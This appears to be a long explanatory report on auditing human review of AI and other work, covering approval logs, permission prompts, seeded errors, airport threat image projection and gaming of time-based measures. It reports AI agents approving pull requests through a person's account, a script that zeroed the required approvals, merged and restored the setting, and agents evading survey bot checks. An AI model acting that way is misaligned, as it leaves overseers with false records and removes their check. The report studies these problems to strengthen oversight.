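Analysts also have to decide who counts as a second person. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged an average of 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's without any human review. When a person did look at an agent's change, it was most often the one who had set the agent to work. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but if the agent is a tool, they are approving their own work, like caseworker 21 confirming the refusal he drafted. An analyst has to choose one of these readings before running the independence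 test, and the choice reverses the result.

Other evidence suggests that people treat agents' code with more suspicion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most had less initial trust in AI-authored changes. People's behaviour may differ from what they report. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

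### Approvals that an agent submitted

All these counts rest on the assumption that an approval from a person's account came from that person. Manji could check this at his own company because he had saved his agents' session transcripts and could match the commands in them to GitHub's records.

He first wrote a test much like those for the benefits office. A merge passes if, before the merge, an account other than the author's approved the exact version merged and the required automated test started and finished successfully on that version. The version matters because authors often add to a change after someone has approved it. In under three weeks, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests for that reason. An analyst who counts approvals in an exported log must leave out the cancelled ones.

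Excluding routine updates by an automated account, all 263 merges into the main version of the code between 3 and 16 October 2026 passed the test. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work, yet the log recorded a two-person check.

Manji had made some of the decisions himself and had an agent pass them on, and he had left others to agents that he had told to review critically. He kept no record of which were which, so this does not show that 71 human reviews were missing, and the right result for the presence test is "cannot tell".

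Agents also had enough access to change the rule. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. An analyst who checks only the current settings would think the rule had applied throughout, so the extract also needs the settings history.

Two other engineers' accounts approved most of the remaining changes. One of these engineers also used agents, which read the change, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer checked the findings and made the decision, and said, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line". The engineer also approved two changes on a condition that nobody had met when they were merged, and GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals.

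Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals towards the rule. The log could then show that an approval came from an account no agent can use, but it still couldn't show how much the account's owner had read.

### Approving an agent's commands one at a time

A coding agent on a programmer's computer can delete files or send data elsewhere. Some products therefore use a permission prompt, which shows the next command and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. These prompts are a product setting rather than a legal requirement for human oversight, and users can switch them off.

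Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex. It published the figure while explaining why an automated check would replace most prompts, so it had a reason to stress the prompts' weakness.

A high approval rate, like a doctor's override rate, does not show carelessness without a measure of error or time. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous commands approves 99%. In an experiment that Anthropic reports in the same article, testers stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

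The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a larger task, so habit alone does not explain why they approve 97% of single commands. But the two rates measure different decisions. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while most single commands are routine steps in work they have already asked for.

The approval rate also depends on which prompts remain. Users can write rules that allow certain commands without asking, and by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had done so for shell commands, which can run other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. If a user sees 100 prompts and refuses three, her approval rate is 97%. If she then writes a rule that covers 60 harmless commands and makes the same decisions as before, she refuses three of 40, and her rate falls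 to 92.5%. She appears more careful even though her judgment has not changed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how behaviour differs with experience. A turn here runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

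The newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and about ten in the second. The 40% figure is for users with about 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the pattern as users moving from approving each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because the user has to notice something and act while the agent is running.

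Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic used its own model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more interruptions. About nine in ten of their turns ran without an interruption, and the interruption rate cannot show whether anybody was watching those turns.

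Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about approving AI agents' actions. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's task went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

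Some prompts don't give users enough information to judge an action, however long they take. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that the user's review had played a part in 105. In 80, the user had allowed all actions in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. A log might record that the user spent a full minute on the prompt, even though she couldn't have learned from the screen whether the command was safe.

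## Testing whether quick reviews miss errors

Organisations require reviews to catch errors, but approval rates and review times show only how reviewers behave. To find out whether quick reviews miss more errors, an analyst needs to know which items contained errors.

### Refusals and the known error rate

Suppose a company requires a second person to check every supplier payment before the money goes out. Software drafts the payment files, and past audits found a wrong amount, supplier or account in about 5% of them. One reviewer checks 2,000 files and refuses 4, meaning that she rejects them, changes them or sends them back. About 100 of the files should be faulty, so she caught at most 4 of 100. In general:

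catch rate ≤ refusal rate ÷ error rate

Her refusal rate is 0.2%, which makes the limit 0.2% ÷ 5%, or 4%. This limit doesn't depend on how long she spent on each file, so it can reveal a reviewer who catches nothing, whether slow or quick.

This test can show that she missed errors, but not that she caught them. If she had refused 100 files, the upper limit on the share of errors she caught would be 100%, but all 100 files might have been sound, in which case she caught no errors and held up 100 correct payments. The error rate must also apply to the files she reviewed. If a software update in the spring cut the rate from 5% to 0.2%, four refusals would be about the right number. Rising approval rates in open-source code review are hard to interpret for the same reason.

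### Checking a sample again

The company can update its error rate by having a second reviewer check a random sample of the files that the first one approved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, recommends a blind audit after the work is finished and counts as a defect anything the task's owner would send back. To keep the audit blind here, the second reviewer should not know the first reviewer's decision or how long it took, so the sample should also include some refused files.

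Suppose the second reviewer checks 200 of the 1,996 approved files and finds 10 faulty ones, or 5%. The 95% interval is about 3% to 9%, so between 55 and 180 faulty payments got through. Even at the lower end, the first reviewer caught at most 4 of 59 errors.

If the second reviewer checks k files and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/k. To show that fewer than 1% of approved payments are faulty, she must check about 300 files and find no errors. She will also miss some errors. If she catches 80% of them and finds 10, the sample probably contained 12 or 13.

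The analyst can use the same method to compare quick approvals with slow ones. Suppose the second reviewer finds 16 faulty files among 200 approvals below the time floor and 4 among 200 above it. This large difference may have arisen before anyone reviewed the files, for example if most of the quick approvals came from one supplier with bad paperwork. Comparing files of the same kind reduces this problem. Planting errors at random avoids it, because quick and slow reviewers then receive the same mix of planted errors.

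### Threats planted in airport X-rays

Airport baggage screening is the best-established use of planted errors, but the idea is older. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to suggestions about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

Threat image projection (TIP) adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. The software chooses the threat and its position at random. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it, and if not, staff inspect the bag further. A screener who misses an artificial threat sees a message about it. The system records every hit and miss, and screeners know this.

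TIP partly remedies missed threats as well as testing for them. People are less likely to find things that rarely occur, and real bombs in hand luggage are extremely rare. Planted threats give screeners more to find, along with feedback they would otherwise never get. The catch rate an airport measures with TIP may therefore be higher than it would be without TIP.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw over four years at one European airport. To test whether threat image projection (TIP) scores reflected real detection performance, they compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests, and a one-standard-deviation rise in TIP score was associated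 with nearly 50% higher odds of finding it.

Planted threats, however, are easier to find than real ones, so a screener who catches 90% of them will probably catch a smaller share of real weapons. One cause may be unrealistic images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from an airport where the usual catch rate was 88%. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun passed through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to spot unrealistic images could score well without becoming better at finding weapons.

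Scoring individual screeners also takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than luck. On average, a screener had to see 125 planted threats for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum usually recommended when a score has consequences for the person, took 214. The number of threats needed grew over the four years because more screeners came close to a perfect score and the test no longer separated them. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

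### Estimating a catch rate from seeded errors

The payments company can do something similar by adding 60 files with known mistakes to the reviewer's queue. If she refuses 42 of them, her catch rate is 70%. Since 60 is a small sample, the true figure could be some way from that. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of seeded errors and z = 1.96, a standard formula gives the 95% interval:

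interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 42 of 60, the interval runs from roughly 58% to 80%. The table shows how it narrows and how many files the reviewer would have to check if 3% of her queue were seeded.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Files reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% | about 670 |
| 60 | 42 | 70% | 58% to 80% | 2,000 |
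| 240 | 168 | 70% | 64% to 75% | 8,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many seeded errors. A company can quickly collect enough results to judge its review process by pooling all its reviewers, but it may need a year or more to collect enough to judge one person.

The log can now link time to errors. Suppose 20 of the 60 seeded files received a review shorter than the time floor:

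| | Below the time floor | Above the time floor |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 20 | 40 |
| Caught | 6 | 36 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 90% |
| 95% interval | 15% to 52% | 77% to 96% |

The intervals do not overlap, so short reviews probably missed more errors here. But finding an error also changes how long a review takes. A reviewer who sees a wrong supplier name on the first line can reject the file in seconds, while one who finds a subtle mistake may spend five minutes writing it up. The analyst can avoid this problem by sorting the seeded files by how long the reviewer spent on the ordinary files just before them.

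Catch rates also need to be read alongside false alarms, since a reviewer who refuses every file catches every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a measure from signal detection theory that combines the two:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. A reviewer who catches 50% of the faulty files and refuses 5% of the sound ones has a d′ of 1.645, as does one who catches 79% and refuses 20%. Both are equally good at telling faulty files from sound ones, but the second is more willing to refuse. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound files would measure a d′ of this size with a standard error of about 0.25, so the true value could easily be 1.2 or 2.1.

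A seeded test also measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to seed, and realistic errors are hard to invent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, and its first 100 planted errors were so basic that the systems found them all immediately. Making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, the deleted text was the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The payments company should likewise seed some files that contain no visible mistakes but lack the supplier's contract.

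### Preventing harm and the ethics of deception

A seeded error that a reviewer misses must not cause harm. TIP is safe because the artificial weapon exists only on the screen. A fake payment could send money to a real account, so the company has to mark each seeded file in a system that reviewers cannot see and block it automatically after the decision. Inventing a supplier is safer than altering a real supplier's file, and inventing a patient is much safer than putting a false diagnosis in a real patient's record. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of seeded items and confirm that every one has been removed. Seeding also takes reviewers' time. If 3% of files are seeded, a reviewer with 100 files a day spends three of those reviews on seeded files.

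Reviewers can know that their employer plants errors, but not which items contain them, or the test would be worthless. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, without their consent, to see whether reviewers would catch them. When the experiment became widely known in 2021, the volunteers objected that the researchers had experimented on them and wasted their time. A leading maintainer banned contributions from the university, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

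Announcing the practice will probably make reviewers more careful, so the measured catch rate would overstate their earlier one. This is a problem for the analyst but not for people who rely on the reviews, because reviewers who cannot tell seeded items from real ones have to take the same care over both. More seriously, reviewers may dismiss a real anomaly as another test. Buser and colleagues warn of a related effect in airports, where screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no artificial threat. This is one reason they do not regard TIP as a replacement for covert tests.

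Deceiving reviewers is hard to justify if the organisation does not use the results to improve the reviews. At a minimum, it should tell reviewers afterwards what they missed, and it should not punish anyone because of a few seeded errors. In the European Union, airport security screeners whose threat image projection (TIP) score falls below a threshold must have further training.

### Whether more time finds more errors

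Lijo borrows a simple model from search theory, which mathematicians developed for problems such as finding ships at sea. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ at five minutes, a reviewer who checks for one minute has an 18% chance of finding the error. Five minutes raises the chance to 63%, ten to 86% and fifteen to 95%. The early minutes raise the chance far more than the later ones, so a minimum time could prevent the worst reviews without improving the rest much. The model assumes that anyone who looks for long enough will find the error, but a reviewer who would not recognise it will miss it however long they look.

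Studies in which researchers control how fast people review provide the best evidence, because people who choose their own pace may slow down for items they find suspicious. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to read abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10% to 26.6%. This was a small pilot study, and the radiologists were not used to the faster speed, but the effect is large.

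Software engineers have long recommended limits on how fast people read code. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found that reviewers who read no more than 200 lines an hour caught only slightly more than half of the defects. Those programmers were checking their own work during a training course, so the figure is a poor guide for someone reading a stranger's code.

Extra time does not always help. In the alert experiment by Baysari and colleagues, students who took longer were no more accurate. Fatigue also involves more than time per item. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more TIP images after ten minutes at the X-ray machine.

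### Planted errors in AI output

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers build small pieces of software with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it.

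Part of this difference must be the time it took to repair the code, so the experiment doesn't show that the others would have succeeded with five more minutes. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Success varied even more with the type of defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A catch rate from a single kind of seeded error could therefore be badly misleading.

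Feedback may help, at least for a while. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though some of that rise may be due to practice. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but one success may have been enough to make participants less attentive.

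Doctors have done no better. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports a 2025 study in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four drafts contained a serious error:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug

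At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe.

The 20 doctors had 80 chances between them to catch an error and caught at most 28. More than one draft in five in this test contained an error. If errors are rarer in practice, the catch rate could be even lower, just as rarity makes real bombs hard to spot. On the other hand, clinicians in a simulation have no patient to worry about, and in ordinary work they often ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how well doctors check the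 drafts they use than of how many faulty messages reach patients.

Lijo ran a related experiment with an AI model as the reviewer, checking short financial briefs against companies' official filings. When he told the model that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. Only the reviewer's belief about the error rate changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of that belief. The result is not evidence about people, but the same mechanism may affect them.

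### Proposals to make seeded errors part of the evidence

Several papers published in 2026 would require organisations to prove that human approval of AI works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of autonomy for AI agents in banks. An agent that needs a person's approval for every important action would sit on a lower tier than one that asks for help only when it is uncertain. A bank could claim the lower tier only if its logs showed that reviewers took time over approvals and sometimes changed or rejected the agent's proposals. The paper also suggests that banks periodically insert a wrong but harmless action, intercept it before it takes effect, and record whether the reviewer stopped it. If reviewers turned out to be approving actions reflexively, the agent would count as more autonomous, whatever its settings.

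*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies using AI agents in their own research report the share of deliberately planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. According to the researchers, nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers.

The small number of human reviews would make that test slow. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and that people read about 50 of them. If 3% of those 50 contained planted flaws, reviewers would take 40 weeks to see 60 of them. Flaws planted across all the agents' work would rarely reach a person. The company would therefore need one test of the whole chain, from monitors to reviewers, and another that gives flawed transcripts directly to the reviewers.

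Even a good score on seeded errors may not carry over to an AI system's own mistakes, which can look right to a reviewer who has just read the system's explanation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* contains a ratio for checking this:

ratio = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors

The payments reviewer missed 18 of 60 seeded errors, or 30%. If a blind second review showed that she had missed 60% of the software's real errors, the ratio of her real miss rate to her seeded miss rate would be 2, and her 70% catch rate on seeded errors would greatly overstate how well she catches real ones. A ratio near 1 would mean that the seeded errors were a fair test. The paper also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer, and that organisations track the catch rate over time, since a reviewer who passes in the first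 month may be approving by habit by the twelfth.

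## How reviewers and managers game the measure

The methods so far assume that reviewers work the same way whether or not anyone is timing them. That is reasonable for the Utah warrants, because the judges had little reason to expect researchers to compare their opening and decision times. The assumption is not reasonable when an employer uses such times to rank or discipline people.

A caseworker in the benefits office keeps a file open for six minutes only because it takes that long to read. If her manager announces that reviews under a minute will count against her, she has a second reason to keep it open. Long times then become weaker evidence of reading, and very short times, the analyst's best evidence of a nominal review, disappear from the log. Once people gain or lose by a measure, it stops tracking what it used to track. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles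 Goodhart.

### Adding time without reading

Most tests on the log have a cheap way round them.

| What the reviewer does | Test that it gets past | Trace that it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the file open and does something else | Minimum dwell time | A long stay without scrolling |
| Scrolls without reading | Minimum active time | The same scrolling speed on every page |
| Weighs down a key or uses a device that moves the mouse | Minimum active time, if the software counts keys or mouse movement | Thousands of identical events |
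| Opens every attachment for a second | Coverage and order | Equal times for documents of unequal length |

A weight resting on a key would keep Epic's activity timer, which stops after five seconds without input, running all day, but it would add no entries to an ordinary audit log that records only which documents people open.

In *The Privacy Placebo*, Guo and Wei (2026) use the term "performative scrolling" for slow scrolling that conveys little information but can look like attention. They studied consent banners and privacy policies, but a reviewer can scroll through a medical file the same way.

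Staff can also change how files are registered or assigned, rather than the recorded times. If an office requires ten minutes of review only for files of more than 3,000 words, a clerk can register a 4,000-word file as two cases. A reviewer who has held a difficult file for three days can reassign it to a colleague, which resets approval latency if the office counts from the latest assignment. The analyst can correct for both by grouping cases by claimant and measuring latency from the file's first arrival.

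### Simulated activity at a bank and in police forces

The best-documented cases of faked activity come from office work in general, not required reviews. In May 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people from its wealth- and investment-management unit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024), the bank's filings with FINRA, the financial industry's regulator, gave the reason as "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". InvestmentNews noted that the filings do not show whether the employees were working from home, and that devices for simulating activity cost less than $20.

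More than 50 officers and civilian staff in British police forces lost their jobs or had to resign over "key jamming" in three years, according to reports cited in HR Grapevine's *'Keyboard jamming'* (2026). One was a detective in Durham whose computer logged more than 16,000 presses of the letter "i" in 90 minutes, about three a second. The Independent's *Detective made laptop type the same key 16,000 times* reports that he jammed keys 38 times over 12 days, for 45 of the 85 hours he was logged in.

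Comparison with colleagues exposed several others. Avon and Somerset Police's *Former officer added to barred list after gross misconduct proven* (2025) describes an audit that flagged a constable because his keystroke total was far higher than those of people in similar roles. HR Magazine's *Police officer found guilty of work avoidance tactics* reports that a Leicestershire officer who held down a key with his watch had used it 83 times as often as the workforce average. Avon and Somerset Police's *Detective dismissed without notice after gross misconduct outcome* (2025) reports that a detective's laptop recorded more than 21 million keystrokes in 2023. Over 220 eight-hour days, that is about 200 a minute, equivalent to typing 40 words a minute without a break.

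These people stood out because they produced far too much activity. Someone who pressed a key a few times a minute would have looked ordinary, so the cases show how investigators catch crude fakes but not how common faking is.

People who simulate activity may still be working. A sergeant whose keystrokes were three to eight times her colleagues' said she had weighed down the keys with a picture frame to keep her laptop awake while she monitored calls on another screen. The misconduct panel still found gross misconduct, according to Avon and Somerset Police's *Sgt X dismissed without notice after gross misconduct ruling* (2026). HR Grapevine's *Police worker 'key-jammed' laptop with nail varnish bottle* (2026) reports that a Norfolk officer who jammed a key with the bottle was revising for an exam and doing other work. A caseworker reading a printed file might jam a key to stop her session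 timing out. Her active time would then be useless as evidence, even though she was reading.

### How managers can flatter the figures

Managers decide how to turn the log's rows into a reported figure, and they can mislead without falsifying anything. A manager could report the active time in case 304 as 43 seconds or 433 by changing the cutoff, or claim 57 minutes by presenting approval latency as "review time". Reporting the mean instead of the median can make reviews look longer, as it did in Utah.

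A fair report gives the definition next to the number, uses the same cutoff every year, and shows the median and the share of very short reviews.

Some managers instead want reviews to look fast. A former Cigna doctor, for example, described speed targets. When Meta (2022) set out to shorten the time that code changes wait for review, it expected that rewarding speed alone could encourage rubber-stamping. It therefore also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, which should fall if reviewers began approving changes without reading them.

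Meta then introduced a feature that offers reviewers another change as soon as they finish one, which raised daily review actions by 17%. Automatic reminders cut the average waiting time by 7%. Meta did not publish the Eyeball Time results with these figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers looked at each change for as long as before.

*Nudge* (2020), a paper on a similar reminder system, measured calendar time because it is easy to observe. It assumed that reminders move work earlier without changing how much effort people put in, and left the effect on quality for later research.

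### Forced waits and mandatory scrolling

A manager can also remove short reviews from the log by locking the approve button for a minute. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong* (2024), a study of problems in software teams, includes a survey about a related idea, a tool that would make code reviewers spend a minimum number of minutes or write a minimum number of words. Most experiments on forced waits involve surveys and consent forms, where researchers can test whether people have read the text.

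Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues set a minimum time for each page of a survey in Mexico, based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute (*Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down*, 2014). Each group had 200 to 250 people.

| | No minimum | Minimum time per page |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 22.7 minutes | 32.6 minutes |
| Followed an instruction hidden in a question | 24.2% | 33.8% |
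| Gave up before the end | 34.6% | 39.8% |
| Complained about the speed | 8.1% | 28.8% |

The wait seems to have made some people more attentive, but two-thirds still missed the hidden instruction. The difference in how many people gave up could be due to chance, but it was larger and statistically significant in another version, where respondents first took a reading test that usually led to a longer minimum wait.

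Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tested 293 parents on the privacy policy of a children's learning website. Some versions kept each section or slide on the screen for at least five seconds. The parents then answered six questions without being able to look back, and the researchers counted five correct answers as a pass. These are four of the six versions:

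| Version | Median time on the policy | Average score | Passed first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, no wait | 10 s | 52% | 17.4% |
| Highlighted text in timed sections | 55 s | 63% | 30.6% |
| The same, with explanations beside the text | 51 s | 52% | 14.5% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 70 s | 60% | 41.7% |

Parents who saw timed sections with explanations spent five times as long as those who saw plain text and scored no better on the quiz. Parents who saw the slides scored highest, but the slides also recapped the key terms as questions and answers, so the wait may not be the reason. The differences in average score across the six versions were small enough to be due to chance. Where a low score did not block consent, 97.3% of the parents who failed the quiz agreed to the policy.

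A wait is even less likely to help if the document is not on the screen. In *Worth the wait*, half of 2,101 survey respondents had to look at a picture of natural scenery for 60 seconds halfway through the survey. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of five measures of answer quality.

Some systems make people scroll to the end before they can click. This guarantees that the last page reached the screen, which is useful for the coverage test, but a reader can get there in seconds. Self-reports are a poor way to judge whether such designs work. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019) found that people reported engaging more with terms when the full text was displayed by default. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, parents given plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on the policy, yet in about four in five answers they agreed that they had read it fully or understood it.

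A forced wait also hides how long each reviewer needed. If the button stays locked for 60 seconds, a reviewer who was ready to approve after eight seconds and one who needed 55 both appear in the log to have taken about a minute. An organisation that wants a lock should therefore log clicks on the locked button, which show when a reviewer was ready to decide. Revilla and colleagues logged such clicks in a survey and found that respondents tried to move on too early an average of 17 times over its 87 pages.

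### What gaming looks like in the data

The most useful sign of a known threshold is bunching, an excess of reviews just above it and a shortage just below. Suppose the benefits office announces that it will look into any confirmation that takes less than 60 seconds. These invented figures compare the month before the announcement with the month after:

| | 50 to 59 seconds | 60 to 69 seconds |
|---|---|---|
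| Before | 62 | 58 |
| After | 14 | 106 |

Review times normally vary smoothly, so neighbouring ten-second bands should hold similar numbers of reviews, as they did before. Afterwards, 48 reviews seem to have crossed the threshold. With 120 reviews in the two bands, a shift of more than about 11 would rarely happen by chance. In a real office, some of the extra reviews might come from well below the lower band, so the analyst should compare the whole distribution before and after.

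The analyst cannot tell which 48 of the 106 reviews above the threshold moved there, so bunching is evidence about the office but not about any one review. The bunching might not be gaming, since caseworkers may have started reading a little more, as the manager wanted. If so, they should scroll further and catch more seeded errors. If they only waited, their last scroll should come as early as before, with a longer pause before the click. A system that rounds times to whole minutes also produces a pile at 60 seconds, so the comparison with the earlier month matters.

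Dwell time that does not vary with document length is a sign of inadequate review, and an auditor can spot it without knowing how long a review should take. Caseworker 21, who spent about two minutes on every kind of refusal, would pass a 60-second test every time but fail this check. It also flags a reviewer who opens a one-page letter and a 40-page report for a second each.

Evenly spaced clicks suggest a script or a device, since people's pauses vary with what they are reading, but the analyst first has to rule out rows the system writes automatically. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for similar signs to find AI agents posing as survey respondents. They checked for typing that was unusually fast or uniform, had too few keystrokes, or included pasting unlike a person's. These checks flagged every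 agent working from simple instructions and none of the 211 people who took the survey in person.

An office can also check written comments by comparing their length with the reviewer's keystrokes. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* made this comparison for the answers of 928 survey participants. A reviewer who leaves an 80-word justification after ten keystrokes probably pasted it, though the text may be a standard paragraph that the office allows.

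A reviewer who keeps a document open for a long time without scrolling can have seen only the part that fit on the screen, and the document may not even have been in front. *Analysing Parallel and Passive Web Browsing Behavior* (2014) points out that people forget pages in background tabs, and that a website's server can only estimate how long they stayed. Software on the reviewer's computer can record which window was in front, which would remove the simplest way of padding dwell time, leaving the document open behind other windows.

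### Defences and what they cost

Using several measures at once makes faking harder, because a reviewer has to fake times, scrolling and document openings that are consistent with each other. Zhang and colleagues found that extra tests generally flagged more online respondents. But the share of real people failing at least one test rose from zero with the typing checks alone to 2.4% with five tests. At that rate, an office with 10,000 reviews a month would get about 240 false flags. Using more measures also means recording more about employees, which privacy and employment law limit.

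Keeping thresholds secret prevents bunching, since reviewers cannot aim just above a number they don't know. In the survey experiment, agents built by experts who had not seen the tests failed every time, while an agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them was never caught by the checks it tried to evade. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost more to run than the survey paid. A reviewer might not mind the slowness, because slow reviews look careful and the agent would still save her time.

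Secret standards are unfair to reviewers, however. A caseworker cannot meet a standard that nobody has told her about, and cannot easily contest a finding based on it. A secret standard may also leak to only some staff, so that the honest ones fail more often. It would be fairer to publish the duty and the kinds of data the office collects. For example, the office could tell caseworkers that they must read the medical letter and that the system records openings and times. It can then keep private only the rules that select reviews for a closer look. Someone should examine each selected review and hear the caseworker's explanation before it has any consequences for her.

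Random sampling is harder to game because a second person checks the sampled decisions, so waiting a minute before clicking does not help the first reviewer. These checks take up the second person's time.

Ma and colleagues instead quizzed parents on a policy and allowed them to consent only after they passed. Parents who failed could reread the policy and retake the quiz, but only 18% to 34% of them passed the second time, depending on the version. About 44% of parents given the strictest version called the process a burden, compared with 17% of those given plain text. Trained reviewers should do better on their own subject, but writing new questions for every file would be expensive.

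Keeping the data out of pay and discipline removes most of the motive for faking, but staff will stop believing that promise if the office breaks it once. The office can still use the log to find overloaded teams, badly designed screens or letters that nobody opens. It gives up some ability to act against a person who approves everything unread, though it still has other ways to find poor work. The constable caught by Avon and Somerset's keystroke audit already had a tutor and an action plan because his managers had noticed problems with his performance before the audit.

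## Privacy, employment law and evidence in court

When an analyst uses a security log to time reviews, the log becomes a record of how each employee works, including how long they paused over a page. It also identifies the people whose files the employee opened. A row showing that caseworker 12 opened a medical letter in case 304 reveals that the claimant has one, and a hospital's log can reveal that a patient attends a psychiatric clinic.

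People whose files are in the system have reason to want a detailed log. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Finland in the case of a nurse with HIV who was also a patient at the hospital where she worked and suspected that colleagues had read her record. She could not prove it because the hospital's system kept only the five most recent consultations, by department. But patients have little to gain if the hospital copies the log to a team that studies working speed.

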